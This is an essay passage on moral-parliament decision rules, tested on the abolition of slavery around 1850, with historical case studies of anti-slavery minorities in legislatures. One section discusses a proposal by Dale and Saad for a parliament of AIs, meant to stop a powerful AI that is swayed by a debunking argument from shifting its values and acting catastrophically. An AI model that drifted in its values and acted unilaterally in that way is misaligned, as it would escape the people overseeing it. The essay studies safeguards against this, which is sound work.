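A moral parliament can reach decisions by several rules, including My Favourite Theory, maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC), approval voting, ranked-choice voting, Nash bargaining and a "moral marketplace" in which each worldview spends its own share of the budget. For one test, Rethink Priorities modelled the effective altruism movement, whose members look for the most effective ways to do good, as a parliament based on a 2019 survey of their moral views. Two-thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of various kinds. The delegates chose among nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes.

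| Rule | Where the money went |
| --- | --- |
| My Favourite Theory | Mostly preventing catastrophes |
| MEC | Shrimp welfare and AI safety |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Spread across causes, with little for standard health projects |
| Moral marketplace and Nash bargaining | Spread most widely |

MEC funded the two projects that had very high stakes under some worldviews. The marketplace and Nash bargaining gave something to the largest number of worldviews. These results fit the theory, but a cause can also win without MEC. Ranked-choice voting chose shrimp because many worldviews ranked it highly. In a later version of the tool for comparing animal charities, Rethink Priorities found that shrimp also won under a Borda vote, which awards points by rank.

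Another test used the Cassandra Fund, an imaginary project that warns the public about threats to human survival in order to get safety laws passed. All the worldviews had equal numbers of delegates. At its default scale, more than a thousand times that of a tuberculosis project, the fund did badly under MEC, Nash bargaining and approval voting. When Rethink Priorities made its scale ten times larger, MEC and Nash bargaining favoured it, but approval voting still didn't.

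Multiplying a view's scores by ten doesn't affect Nash bargaining if all the scores increase together. The Nash result is consistent with this, because raising the scale of only one project makes it better compared with the other projects according to each worldview that values it, so the representatives of those worldviews want to spend more on it. Budget shares therefore protect against a view that inflates everything it cares about, but not against an exaggerated estimate of what one project can do if many views accept that estimate.

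The test closest to the 1850 case would give a single worldview 5 per cent of the delegates and then raise its stakes, but neither of these tests does that. The numbers are also partly a matter of choice, because Rethink Priorities set the default scales so that worldviews would rank the projects in intuitive ways, and its researchers found it hard to agree on the settings. They warn that the tool may not fit deontologists, who may care more about what is permissible than about how much good a project does. That would apply to many abolitionists. The tool divides money among projects, so it could fund a campaign against slavery, but it has no option for a demand that people stop enslaving others.

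## The objection that prejudice enters with the credences

Every rule so far has started from the 5 delegates that the person in 1850 gave to abolitionism. A critic can object that the choice of rule matters less than who sets the credences, because prejudice does most of its harm at that stage. If she grew up among slaveholders, read their newspapers and made her living from their cotton, she might well have given abolitionism one delegate or none, and no method of bargaining or voting would have corrected that.

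### What the 5 per cent measures

The 0.05 could be how strongly she believes in abolitionism, how strongly the evidence available to her supports it, or what share of people in her society hold it. These can differ widely. Suppose a young man in 1858 has trained to run a plantation, and his uncle owns one. He finds abolitionists rude and extreme, and gives their view a credence of 0.01. He would lose his career and his place in the family if he agreed with them, but neither loss bears on whether slavery is wrong. The evidence might support a credence of 0.6 or 0.9, while the share of his neighbours who are abolitionists might be zero.

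If a moral parliament used the credences that the evidence supports, the problem of the correct minority might disappear. By 1850, Frederick Douglass had published an account of his life in slavery, and Britain's Caribbean colonies had been free of slavery for 12 years. If such evidence supported a credence above one half in abolitionism, even following My Favourite Theory would have ended slavery. But nobody can look up the credence that the evidence supports, and a person who could work it out reliably would need much less protection from the prejudices of her time.

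Computer scientists often instead base a theory's credence on the share of people who endorse it. *Accounting for Context* defines credence this way, but adds in a footnote that it may also express one individual's confidence. Its closing example uses the individual meaning. A digital assistant helps a woman called Sally choose between holidays in Malaga and Lanzarote, and learns from their conversation how much weight she gives to carbon emissions and to good-value hotels. Szabo and colleagues' earlier paper on fanaticism also defined credence as social support, and Ecoffet and Lehman suggest surveys as a source of credences for software agents.

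The same formulas work with either meaning of "credence", but the reasons for using them change. Weighting each theory by its support has a democratic justification when a robot serves a whole town. That justification doesn't apply to a person trying to find out whether slavery is wrong, because most of her neighbours could be mistaken. *Accounting for Context* counts an outcome as fanatical when a theory that very few people in a society advocate has an outsized effect. If credence means popularity, abolition in 1850 would count as fanatical simply because few people supported it.

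She might still treat popularity as evidence. Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that a majority is very likely to be right if its members judge independently and each is right more often than not. Suppose each of 100 people has a 60 per cent chance of being right about slavery, and 95 accept it while 5 reject it. If she started at even odds and all 100 had judged independently, the odds for slavery would be 1.5^90 to 1, which is more than a thousand trillion to one. But if the 95 had all taken their opinion from one source, they would count as one judge, and five independent abolitionists would make the odds about 5 to 1 against slavery.

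Neither assumption is realistic. Defenders of slavery shared churches, newspapers and financial interests, and abolitionists also learned from one another. The calculation shows only that agreement among 95 people may be very weak evidence, and that a survey can't reveal this by counting how many people hold each view.

### Abolition's seats by headcount

The nearest thing to a survey of abolitionism in 1850 is the vote for anti-slavery parties in American presidential elections. The Liberty Party, founded by anti-slavery campaigners in 1840, won about 7,000 votes that year, or 0.3 per cent, which would be less than one seat in a moral parliament of a hundred. It won 2.3 per cent in 1844. The Free Soil Party, which absorbed most of the Liberty Party, won about 10 per cent in 1848 and 5 per cent in 1852.

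These figures are poor measures of support for abolition. The Free Soil Party opposed the spread of slavery into new territories but did not propose to abolish it in the states that had it. Some of its supporters mainly wanted to keep the new land for white workers. On the other hand, some abolitionists refused on principle to vote, and women, who did much of the movement's work, weren't allowed to.

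The largest group left out is the enslaved. The 1850 census counted 3.2 million of them in a population of 23.2 million, or about 14 per cent, and none of them could vote. Nobody surveyed their opinions either, but suppose they all opposed slavery. If 5 per cent of everyone else did too, as in the 1852 vote, abolition would have about 18 seats in a hundred.

The table applies two of the earlier rules to these numbers, using the scores from the 1850 parliament. The Nash rule uses each view's worst option as the fallback. S is again the number of majority units that equal one abolitionist unit.

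| Whose views count | Seats for abolition | Chance of gradual emancipation under the Nash rule | S above which MEC chooses immediate abolition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voters in 1844 | 2 | 20% | 88 |
| Voters in 1852 | 5 | 50% | 34 |
| Voters in 1848 | 10 | 100% | 16 |
| Everyone, including the enslaved | 18 | 100% | 8 |

Counting the enslaved also changes the results under rules that gave abolition nothing when it had 5 delegates. With 18, it passes the threshold for gradual emancipation under both variance normalisation (15 per cent) and Lockhart's scale (17 per cent). A trimmed average that drops up to 10 per cent at each end can no longer exclude abolition entirely. Under Bostrom's imaginary lottery, the majority would expect only 0.82 and would prefer gradual emancipation, which it rates at 0.9, so all 100 delegates could agree to vote for gradual emancipation.

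The result also depends on which population is counted. Enslaved people made up about 58 per cent of the population of South Carolina in 1850, so abolition would have had a majority in a count of everyone in the state but almost no support in a count of its voters.

These figures support the critic, but the choice of rule still matters. My Favourite Theory and the weighted median still keep slavery when abolition has 18 seats. When abolition has only 5 seats and S is 40, MEC abolishes slavery at once, while the trimmed average keeps it.

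Under MEC, though, prejudice can affect S as well as the credence. Suppose that without prejudice the person would have a credence of 0.05 and an S of 40, and would choose immediate abolition. If prejudice halves both numbers, MEC recommends gradual emancipation. If it halves both again, MEC recommends keeping slavery. The abolitionist view's influence depends on the product of the two numbers, so the second halving reduces it to a sixteenth of what it was originally.

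A moral parliament can't help a view that nobody has put forward, however much influence it gives small parties. In much of history, abolition might have had no seats. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Brown says that people in many civilisations questioned slavery and enslaved people sometimes attacked it, but no lasting or successful moral campaign against it arose until the British movement of the 1700s. He infers that opposition to slavery was not inevitable.

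### Anderson on power and moral argument

In *Moral bias and corrective practices* (2015), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson explains why careful thought did so little to correct these credences. White abolitionists argued from abstract principles such as the Golden Rule, but slaveholders accepted the principles and disputed how they applied. A slaveholder could say that he treated his slaves as he would want to be treated if he were a slave. Both sides also shared many racist and authoritarian assumptions, so making their beliefs more consistent didn't clearly favour abolition.

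Elizabeth Anderson thinks that power biases moral reasoning. People who can impose rules on others tend to find those rules acceptable, and they can usually ignore complaints. In a podcast interview, Examining Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she gives the example of slaveholders who wrote volumes claiming that slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. She replies that a steady stream of slaves escaped to the North, while no such stream of free workers went south to ask for enslavement.

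Anderson's remedy is contention, which means challenging the rules through action as well as argument. Slaves ran away, left plantations without a pass, broke tools and killed their owners' pigs for food. She reads each act as a declaration that the person did not accept the system. Former slaves published accounts of what they had endured, and abolitionists organised petitions and boycotted sugar. In her view, contention forced powerful people to notice objections they had been able to ignore.

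She compares these practices to a double-blind drug trial, in which neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the real drug, so their hopes can't distort the results. The conclusions may still be wrong, but they deserve more confidence than those reached without the precaution. In a later talk, *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) applies the idea to moral progress. One can call a change progress without assuming that the new view is right, if people reached it through learning or by reducing bias.

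The comparison with drug trials is helpful but incomplete. Researchers can repeat a trial or check whether patients who took the drug lived longer, but any similar check on a moral conclusion relies on some moral view about which results are good.

Anderson's argument also rests on a particular view of morality. She describes moral inquiry as a search for principles that everyone could agree to live under. On that view, the refusal of 3.2 million people to accept slavery is close to decisive, however small a share of the population they are. Someone who thought morality came from scripture could accept all of Anderson's facts and still deny that the slaves' refusal settled anything. The parliament is for people who are unsure which view is correct, so it can't assume Anderson's.

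### How far the history supports her

One abolition is a small basis for a general theory of moral progress, and the American case ended in a civil war. Britain abolished slavery in its colonies through Parliament, after decades of petitions and sermons by people who weren't enslaved. Moral argument may have done more there than in the United States, although a large slave revolt in Jamaica in 1831 also put pressure on Parliament. Anderson's lecture *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014) also covers Haiti and Jamaica, and describes how freed people disputed the terms on which they would work and so helped to decide what freedom meant. That is evidence about how societies worked out the meaning of freedom after slavery, rather than about what persuaded people to end it.

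Another difficulty is that some groups, such as animals, young children and future people, can't organise, petition or boycott. Yet many countries have laws against cruelty to animals and against child labour, largely because other people argued on behalf of animals and children. Contention therefore can't be the only way to correct a moral bias, though it may be the most effective way when the victims can use it.

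Contention can also support the wrong side. The slave states seceded in 1860 and 1861 and fought a war to keep slavery, a much more forceful refusal to accept the rules than breaking tools. Anderson can reply that contention corrects bias only when it comes from people with less power. That seems right here, but many slaveholders saw themselves as a minority threatened by a more powerful North.

### Whose abolitionism?

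Anderson's account applies to the scores in the 1850 parliament as well as the number of delegates. Condorcet, whose theorem supports trusting majorities, was an abolitionist, but he wanted emancipation to take decades, partly because he feared that ending slavery at once would wreck the economy. Yet he wanted women to have equal rights immediately, because denying them equality violated their rights. He accepted that slavery also violated people's rights, so Anderson suspects that he was biased when he asked only the slaves to wait.

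In the 1850 parliament, gradual emancipation scored 0.5 on the abolitionist view. An abolitionist like Condorcet might have given it 0.9. An enslaved woman of 40, who could expect to die before she was freed, might have given it 0.1. With 5 delegates and an S of 40, her score and his lead to different policies under MEC.

| Score for gradual emancipation on the abolitionist view | Keep slavery | Gradual emancipation | Immediate abolition | MEC chooses |
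| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 2.655 | 2 | Gradual emancipation |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.855 | 2 | Immediate abolition |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.055 | 2 | Immediate abolition |

If free abolitionists like Condorcet supplied the scores, the parliament could give their view enough influence to decide the matter and still leave people enslaved for decades. Getting the credence right wouldn't prevent this, so the person would also have to ask who was describing the view.

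### Learning from testimony

A defender of the parliament can reply that credences should change with new evidence. If the slaves' escapes and testimony were strong evidence, the person in 1850 should have taken them into account before allocating delegates.

Suppose 60 of the 95 majority delegates defend slavery by claiming that slaves are contented, while the other 35 appeal to scripture or property rights. She reads several accounts by former slaves and learns how many people risk their lives to escape. She judges this evidence to be a hundredth as likely if slaves are contented as it is under any of the other views, including abolitionism. The 60 delegates shrink to 0.6, so the total falls from 100 to 40.6, and abolitionism's share rises from 5 per cent to about 12 per cent (5 out of 40.6).

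That is enough to make gradual emancipation certain under the Nash rule. But most of the credence has gone to the defences based on scripture and property, because evidence about how slaves felt can't refute a view on which their feelings don't matter. Those defences now have about 86 per cent between them.

A real person might also move from one defence of slavery to another to avoid the conclusion. If she already believed slavery was acceptable and looked for reasons afterwards, refuting one reason would barely affect her total credence that it was acceptable. She might also disbelieve the testimony. Southern courts generally refused to let black people testify against white people, and anyone who had grown up with that rule might dismiss such testimony in books too. Her prejudice would then affect how she used the evidence, as well as her starting credence.

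### Discounting interested beliefs

Another reply is to reduce confidence in beliefs that serve the people who hold them. This resembles philosophers' debunking arguments, which cast doubt on a belief by explaining where it came from. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) give an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce, in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

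A slaveholder's belief that slavery is acceptable looks a little like the belief from the pill. He would probably have held it whether or not it was true, because his income depended on it. If the person in 1850 halves the weight of the majority's 95 delegates for this reason, abolitionism's share rises from 5 to 9.5 per cent. She would have to divide the majority's weight by 19 to give the two sides equal shares.

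She has no obvious principle for deciding how large the discount should be. The pill is also no evidence that baobabs come from somewhere else, just as a discredited defence of slavery is no evidence for abolition. The lost credence goes to abolitionism only because the example includes no other views.

The discount also helps fringe views. Someone who believes that ploughing is mass murder can point out that nearly everybody benefits from farming and so has an interest in thinking ploughing permissible. If the decision-maker divides her confidence in the ordinary view by 19 again, her credence in the worm view rises from one in a million to about one in 53,000. Under MEC, she would then have to leave some fields unploughed once S reached about 10,500, instead of 200,000.

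Debunking arguments could also hurt abolitionism. Dale and Saad cite such arguments against several kinds of moral belief, including egoism, the desire for retribution and the preference for our own species. They also cite Joshua Greene's claim that deontological values, which concern rights and duties, are less justified than values based on consequences. Many abolitionists based their view on every person's right to be free. If Greene is correct, their view might lose credence while a defence of slavery based on economic benefits lost none.

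The broadest debunking arguments would leave the parliament with almost no credible views. According to one such argument, evolution shaped all our values without regard to moral truth, so we should expect all of them to be badly mistaken. Dale and Saad find such arguments less plausible than those that target particular values. They note that a person can reasonably reject an argument that would overturn most of what she believes.

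Dale and Saad also suggest that debunking could affect whose preferences an AI should take into account. One might exclude the preferences of people whose outlook came entirely from discredited beliefs about insiders and outsiders, or admit a group that others had excluded out of bias, such as digital minds. In 1850, admitting the enslaved would have raised abolition's share by headcount from 5 to 18 per cent. Excluding everyone with a racist outlook would have had a less predictable effect, because it would also have excluded many white abolitionists.

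### Correcting one option at a time

The reliability multipliers in *Accounting for Context* formalize such discounts. Because each option has its own multipliers, the robot could enter a room that every theory ranked lower. Szabo and Modgil prove that the problem extends beyond that example, because suitable multipliers can turn any starting credences into any others, as long as none is zero. Any rule that responds to credences as MEC does can then override a unanimous ranking.

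The same thing could happen to someone correcting her prejudices in 1850. Suppose she considers only two options, keeping slavery as it is and reviving the Atlantic slave trade. As before, the majority scores these at 1 and 0.5 and the abolitionists at 0 and −2, so both sides prefer the first. She has read much testimony that discredits the majority's claims about existing plantations, so she cuts the majority's reliability on the first option to 0.02. She has read nothing about a revived trade, so she leaves the majority's reliability on the second option unchanged.

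The majority's credence for keeping slavery falls from 0.95 to about 0.28, and that option now scores 0.28. Reviving the trade still gets 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.375, so MEC recommends it. Her attempt to correct a bias in favour of slavery has led to a policy that is worse than keeping slavery according to both views. If she distrusts the majority view, she should distrust it on both options, at least until she has a reason to treat them differently.

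Szabo and Modgil say they aren't claiming people should adjust their credences with these formulas. But slaveholders could have used some of the reasons they give for an adjustment. One is supererogation, or doing more good than morality requires. They suggest lowering the credence in a theory that demands such an act. A slaveholder could have called freeing his slaves an act of generosity and argued for a lower credence in the view that he had to do it.

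### Reserved seats

The person could instead give the enslaved a fixed number of seats, regardless of her confidence in their view. If she reserved 14 seats for them, to match their share of the population, and divided the other 86 according to her original credences, abolition would have about 18 seats. Even if prejudice then lowered her credence in abolition to zero, abolition would keep 14 seats. Under the Nash rule with worst-option fallbacks, 10 seats are enough to secure gradual emancipation.

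Reserving seats for the enslaved would change what the parliament represents. Delegates were supposed to stand for moral views that might be true, not for groups of people, and a group can be large without being right. It would also beg the question against defenders of slavery who thought the enslaved had no claim to a say, because anyone who reserves the seats has already rejected that part of the majority view.

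One can still defend the seats without assuming that slavery is wrong. A judge hears both parties, even when she expects one to lose, because hearing only one would make her judgement unreliable. The person in 1850 could reason the same way about slavery, a dispute in which one side had written nearly all the books and laws.

It is harder to decide who else should have seats. If seats were allotted by number to every creature a decision affected, insects would hold practically all of them. If she restricted seats to those who can speak for themselves, she would include the enslaved and exclude worms, but she would also exclude infants, most animals and everyone not yet born, even though the case for reserved seats was that people without a say are easy to ignore.

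### Parliaments made of machines

Dale and Saad worry that a powerful AI might encounter a debunking argument, change its values and do something catastrophic. An AI that never responded to such arguments could also go wrong, because some of them may be sound. They therefore propose giving power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only when enough of them agreed. An argument that misled one member would be unlikely to mislead all of them.

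As an illustration, Dale and Saad propose an experiment, which they don't report having run. Three copies of the language model GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. The copies read made-up evidence that evolution explains why humans think premature death is bad. They then vote on whether to kill a fictional person in return for a slightly larger budget. The parliament passes the test if at least one copy votes against.

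Unlike Bostrom's parliament, theirs doesn't weight members by credence, so nobody has to decide whether abolitionism deserves 2 delegates or 18. If action requires unanimity, a single member can block it. Under that rule, one abolitionist in Congress could have blocked the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which forced the free states to help return people who had escaped slavery.

But one defender of slavery could also have blocked abolition for ever. Dale and Saad favour inaction because they think a wrong change in values is more likely to be catastrophic than a delay, and they accept that this won't hold in every situation. It didn't hold in 1850, when the catastrophe was already under way. If slavery had needed a unanimous vote every year to remain legal, the lone abolitionist could have ended it. Such a rule protects whichever policy continues when nobody acts, so whoever chooses that policy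 has much of the power that setting the credences would otherwise give.

Language models could also serve as delegates in a parliament that does use credences. Each model might represent one moral theory, revise the answers the others proposed, and score the results from 0 to 1. If the system then multiplied each score by the credence in that model's theory and chose the answer with the highest total, it would be applying MEC on a common scale. With a 5 per cent credence in abolitionism, it would again keep slavery.

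Even if the delegates are automated, someone still has to choose the credences. If the designers took them from a survey, the result would depend on whom they asked. If they let a model infer them from its training text, views would count according to how much their supporters had written. Under that method, the views of slaves in 1850 would have counted for less because teaching a slave to read was a crime in several Southern states.

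## What anti-slavery minorities obtained in real legislatures

Bostrom expected the delegates of a weakly supported moral theory to get their way on some issues by conceding others. Real legislators often make such trades, and anti-slavery members in the United States and Britain had chances to do so while slavery was still legal. Four episodes between 1833 and 1850 show what they could offer, what they obtained and who bore the burden.

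### Eight years without a debate

In 1835, the American Anti-Slavery Society began sending Congress petitions to abolish slavery in the District of Columbia, where Congress clearly had the power to legislate. On 26 May 1836, the House of Representatives voted 117 to 68 to set aside all petitions about slavery without printing or discussing them. The House renewed this "gag rule" in later sessions. In January 1840, it voted 114 to 108 to adopt a standing rule against even receiving the petitions.

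In *The Gag Rule, Congressional Politics, and the Growth of Anti-Slavery Popular Politics*, Jenkins and Stewart (2003) follow the votes on the gag rule until the House repealed it in 1844. The rule's opponents, led by the former president John Quincy Adams, had almost nothing to trade, but they could take up time. Members presented petitions state by state, starting in the north, so a quarrel over one from New England delayed southerners who wanted to present their own.

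Adams also found ways around the rule. In 1842, he submitted a petition to remove him as chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, supposedly from a group of Georgians, and used it to start a debate on slavery. According to the U.S. House of Representatives, his opponents then tried to censure him, but the House shelved the motion by 106 to 93.

The House repealed the gag rule on 3 December 1844, by 108 to 80, mainly because its membership had changed; bargaining inside the chamber played little part. Three-quarters of the members were new. The new northern Democrats voted 51 to 21 for repeal, while northern Democrats who had served in the previous Congress voted 8 to 4 to keep the rule. The abolitionist Liberty Party had won an average of only 3.6 per cent of the vote in the newcomers' districts, but in 15 northern races its vote was larger than the gap between the Democratic and Whig candidates.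 Jenkins and Stewart think that pressure from Liberty voters probably mattered, though too few members changed their votes to test their reasons statistically.

The minority had won the right to be heard, but slavery in the District of Columbia lasted until 1862. Enslaved people suffered most from the delay. The gag rule had also restricted white northerners' right to petition, and Finkelman (2003), in *The Constitutional Legacy of Slavery*, argues that this backfired because it let abolitionists say that slavery threatened everyone's liberties.

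The example of the 1850 parliament assumes that slavery is on the agenda, so it has no gag rule. Newberry and Ord leave the agenda to common sense, but someone who lived among slaveholders might see no moral question in buying cotton or hiring a neighbour's slave. Her 5 abolitionist delegates would then never vote or bargain on slavery. Letting the delegates set the agenda by majority vote wouldn't help, since the other 95 could keep slavery off it.

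### Two votes in Ohio

Ohio was a free state, but its "Black Laws" kept black residents out of the public schools, barred them from testifying against white people and required them to post a $500 bond to settle there. In the winter of 1848–49, neither the Democrats nor the Whigs controlled the Ohio House, and the two parties were fighting over seats from Cincinnati. *The Color Line in Ohio* (Quillin, 1913) describes how Norton Townshend and John Morse, two members of the small Free Soil group, held the balance of power and made a deal with the Democrats.

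The two men helped the Democrats with the disputed seats and with appointments to state offices. In return, the Democrats supported repealing most of the Black Laws and electing Salmon Chase, a Free Soil lawyer, to the United States Senate. The Ohio House voted for repeal by 52 to 10 on 30 January 1849, as reported in *Alfred J. Anderson to Frederick Douglass, February 3, 1849*. State legislatures chose U.S. senators at the time, and Ohio's elected Chase on 22 February.

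This is the closest of the four episodes to what Bostrom described. The two men gave up something they cared little about and got two things they cared about a great deal. They made up less than 3 per cent of the 72-member House. Under the Nash rule, a view that small is guaranteed only concessions that set the majority back by less than 3 per cent of its range. Repeal may have been that small a loss for most members. A six-year Senate seat was worth much more, and they got it because the two large parties were so evenly matched.

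The 1850 parliament could produce the same situation. Suppose the 95 majority delegates divide 48 to 47 over a national bank, which matters more to them than slavery, and the option with the most votes wins. The 47 can win on the bank if the 5 abolitionists join them, so they have a reason to offer gradual emancipation in exchange. The 48 then have a reason to match the offer. If the 95 divide 60 to 35, the 60 win however the abolitionists vote, so neither side has a reason to offer them anything. The abolitionists' influence falls from very large to nothing, although the person's credence in abolitionism is 0.05 in both cases.

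An even split doesn't guarantee a small minority influence, because the two large groups may prefer to deal with each other. The 47 could accept defeat on the bank in return for a promise that slavery would stay. Jenkins and Stewart describe the gag rule as this kind of bargain. Martin Van Buren, who built the Democratic Party as an alliance of northerners and southerners, supported the rule because the alliance would last longer if Congress didn't discuss slavery.

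The large parties can also change the voting rule. When the US House met in December 1849, about nine Free Soil members kept either party from getting the majority needed to elect a Speaker. After nearly three weeks, the House decided that the candidate with the most votes would win even without a majority, and on the 63rd ballot it elected Howell Cobb, a slaveholder from Georgia.

It's hard to know how much of the Ohio repeal was due to the deal. Only six Whigs and four Democrats voted against repeal in the House, and Anderson's letter mentions several state senators who had pledged before the election to oppose the Black Laws, so repeal might have won some of its votes without a trade. But Quillin judged that it went against popular opinion, and in a letter of May 1849 Chase described local Democrats who had fiercely denounced it, so Democratic legislators may well have needed a reason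 to vote for it.

Chase's own account needs some caution. In a letter of 20 January 1849, printed in *Selected Letters of Salmon P. Chase*, he called repeal "dearer to me than any political elevation whatever", a month before the same deal made him a senator. In a later letter, he argued that the Free Soil members could also have won laws against kidnapping and against using state jails to hold fugitive slaves if they had all satisfied the Democrats over the disputed seats. He may have been right, but the argument also suited him because he had gained most from the deal.

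The Whigs lost seats and offices because of the bargain. Black Ohioans gained a great deal from it, but they still couldn't vote or sit on juries, and some of the gains didn't last. The State Historical Society of Iowa notes that Ohio soon added new Black Laws, and that its House didn't vote to repeal the remaining ones until 1886, by 62 to 28.

### What the Compromise of 1850 exchanged

Chase found that his Senate seat gave him little control over the Senate's business. The two main parties chose committee members in private meetings, and he wrote in December 1849 that he had not been invited to the Democrats' meeting.

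In 1850, Congress was arguing about slavery in the land that the United States had taken from Mexico. Senator Henry Clay proposed a settlement, most of which went into a single bill. ProQuest's *31st Congress* describes how northern and southern opponents blocked the bill, after which Senator Stephen Douglas divided it into separate bills that passed with different majorities. Two of the laws that Congress passed that September dealt directly with slaves and slaveholders. The House approved a ban on the slave trade in the District of Columbia by 124 to 59, and the Fugitive Slave Act by 109 to 76.

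The reference article *Compromise of 1850* explains that northerners of both parties and Whigs from the border states ended the slave trade in the District of Columbia, while southerners and northern Democrats passed the Fugitive Slave Act. It concludes that neither side made any real concessions.

This episode complicates the earlier finding that a minority does better when issues are negotiated together. A hypothetical legislature has 45 northerners, 45 southerners and 10 moderates who would vote for almost anything that kept the peace. One bill helps the North and hurts the South, and the other does the reverse, but each side minds its loss more than it values its gain. If the legislature combines the bills, 90 members vote against the package. If it votes on them separately, each passes by 55 to 45, and both sides end up with a pair of laws they like less than having neither. Negotiating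 over both bills together would have avoided this, since neither side would have agreed to the package.

Committed opponents of slavery had little to bargain with in 1850. From 1 January 1851, traders could no longer bring slaves into the District of Columbia to sell them, but vLex's *Compromise of 1850* records that Congress rejected a proposal to abolish slavery itself there.

The Fugitive Slave Act harmed Black people in the free states. People claimed as fugitives had no right to a jury, and a section quoted in Milestone Documents' *Compromise of 1850* barred them from testifying. The official who decided the case received $10 for sending the accused south and $5 for releasing them. Free people were in danger too, because they couldn't testify that the claimant had the wrong person. The law also forced bystanders to help with captures, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's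 *Compromise of 1850*.

Finkelman thinks the Act passed the House only because Douglas persuaded some northern members to stay away. This is possible, but most of the members who didn't vote would have had to be opponents. Quitt, in *The Compromise of 1850*, counts 140 members from free states and 91 from the South at the start of that Congress. Only 185 members voted on the Act, so about 46 didn't. Opponents needed 33 more votes for a tie, which would have defeated the Act.

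A northern member could help his party by staying away from the vote instead of voting for a law his constituents hated. Delegates in the 1850 parliament, however, can only vote for an option or trade their votes, and any concession they make appears in the vote count.

### Twenty million pounds

Britain's Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 is the nearest historical match for gradual emancipation with payment to the owners, the middle option in the 1850 parliament. Rael's *A Compact for the Good of America?* contrasts the United States, where ending slavery took a war, with Britain and other empires, which ended colonial slavery by "the strokes of imperial pens". But the British government also bargained over the terms, mostly with the slaveholders.

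By 1833, opponents of slavery were no longer a tiny minority in the House of Commons. The Reform Act of 1832 had abolished many small boroughs where wealthy men, including some planters and merchants, could buy a seat. In the election that followed, more than a hundred of the 658 members elected had pledged to support abolition, and petitions against slavery carried over a million signatures. The West India interest, a few dozen members with ties to the plantations, was now the small minority with the most at stake.

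The slaveholding minority bargained well. In May 1833, the colonial secretary, Edward Stanley, proposed a loan of £15 million to the slaveholders and 12 years of "apprenticeship", during which former slaves would have to keep working for their owners, mostly without pay. The slaveholders objected, and the government turned the loan into a gift of £20 million, around 40 per cent of what it spent in a normal year. The slaveholders could bargain because the government wanted the cooperation of the colonial assemblies, which planters controlled and which could make emancipation much harder to carry out.

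The abolitionists accepted the payment to slave owners, although many of them denied that anyone could be owed money for a slave. They had enough support to improve the other half of the bargain, the apprenticeship. In July, their leader in the Commons, Thomas Fowell Buxton, moved to shorten it and lost by only 158 to 151. Stanley then cut the term, and the final Act set it at six years for field workers and four for others.

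British taxpayers provided the £20 million. The former slaves, about 800,000 people, received none of it, and those made apprentices had to work up to 45 hours a week without wages. Only children under six were free when the Act took effect on 1 August 1834. After further protests in Britain and resistance in the colonies, apprenticeship ended for everyone in 1838, two years early for field workers.

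The Act therefore supports the claim that a small group can win a large concession on the issue it cares about most, but the small group here was the slaveholders, who lost on the main question but got very good terms. A procedure that protects minorities with a lot at stake would presumably keep protecting the defenders of slavery after they became the minority.

### Seats for people who could not vote

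Unlike the 1850 parliament, which allots seats by credence, Congress allotted seats in a way that favoured the slave states. Every state had two senators, so in 1849 the 15 slave states had as many as the 15 free states despite having fewer people. In the House, seats depended on population, and the Constitution's three-fifths clause added three-fifths of a state's slaves to its free population. After the census of 1830, the slave states held 98 of the 240 seats. If only free people had counted, they would have held 73.

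Finkelman believes the House would probably never have adopted a gag rule without the three-fifths clause. The vote counts support this for the strict rule of 1840, but much less for the earlier ones. If the slave states' 25 extra seats had gone to free states, at most about 25 votes would have switched from yes to no.

| Vote on a gag rule | Result | Switched votes needed to defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
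| May 1836 | 117–68 | 25 |
| January 1837 | 129–69 | 30 |
| December 1837 | 122–74 | 24 |
| January 1840 | 114–108 | 3 |

Many of the replacements would have supported the early gags. From Jenkins and Stewart's figures, about 58 per cent of the northern members who voted in May 1836 backed the first gag, so it would very likely still have passed. In January 1840, only about a third of northern members voted for the strict rule, so it would almost certainly have failed.

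Counting votes this way may understate what the clause did. Finkelman argues that with fewer southerners in Congress, northerners would have had more power within the Democratic Party, and the early gag rules were meant to keep that party together. Rael adds that party leaders needed southern votes in the House, so they gave southerners more than their share of federal jobs and judgeships.

Marquette University Law School's *What Difference Did the Constitution’s Three-Fifths Clause Really Make?* (2013) compares the clause with a full count of everyone, free and enslaved. By that comparison, the clause cost the South two or three seats in the House. In 1850, the southern states had about 39 per cent of the total population but 38 per cent of the seats.

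Whether the three-fifths clause gave the South too many seats or too few depends on whether one compares it with counting all the slaves or none, but neither comparison accounts for who chose the members. The earlier headcount assigned the seats of the enslaved to abolition. Under the clause, the enslaved made up about 9 per cent of the population counted for seats in 1850, but free voters in the slave states filled those seats. Someone who tried to correct her credences by counting everyone slavery affected could make the same mistake if she let slaveholders describe what the enslaved believed.

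### Interests and theories

Real legislators differ from imaginary delegates in ways that can help or hurt a minority. A northern Democrat could lose his seat if a few per cent of his voters moved to the Liberty Party, and this pressure probably helped to end the gag rule. The majority delegates in the 1850 parliament have no voters to lose. Ohio's Democrats also wanted offices such as judgeships, which the Free Soil members could help them get. A delegate representing the theory that scripture permits slavery does not want an office, so the minority cannot offer help getting one in exchange for a vote.

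Votes in Congress are also a poor measure of support for abolition. Many of the 68 members who opposed the first gag rule were defending the right to petition, and Jenkins and Stewart note that most white northerners had little sympathy for the slaves. Counting those 68 votes as 37 seats in a hundred for abolition would greatly overestimate the minority's strength.

The most important difference is that delegates in a moral parliament have no reason of their own to ignore harm to people who can't vote. In three of the four episodes, legislators reached agreement partly by sacrificing the interests of such people: fugitives in 1850, apprentices in the Caribbean, and the black Ohioans whom the repeal left without the vote. A politician could gain from a deal that harmed people who would never vote for or against him. An abolitionist delegate represents a moral theory that counts those harms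 as losses, so the delegate can't ignore them. If a deal would free some people and send others back to slavery, the abolitionists' score for it should include both effects, though whoever supplies the score may still get it wrong.

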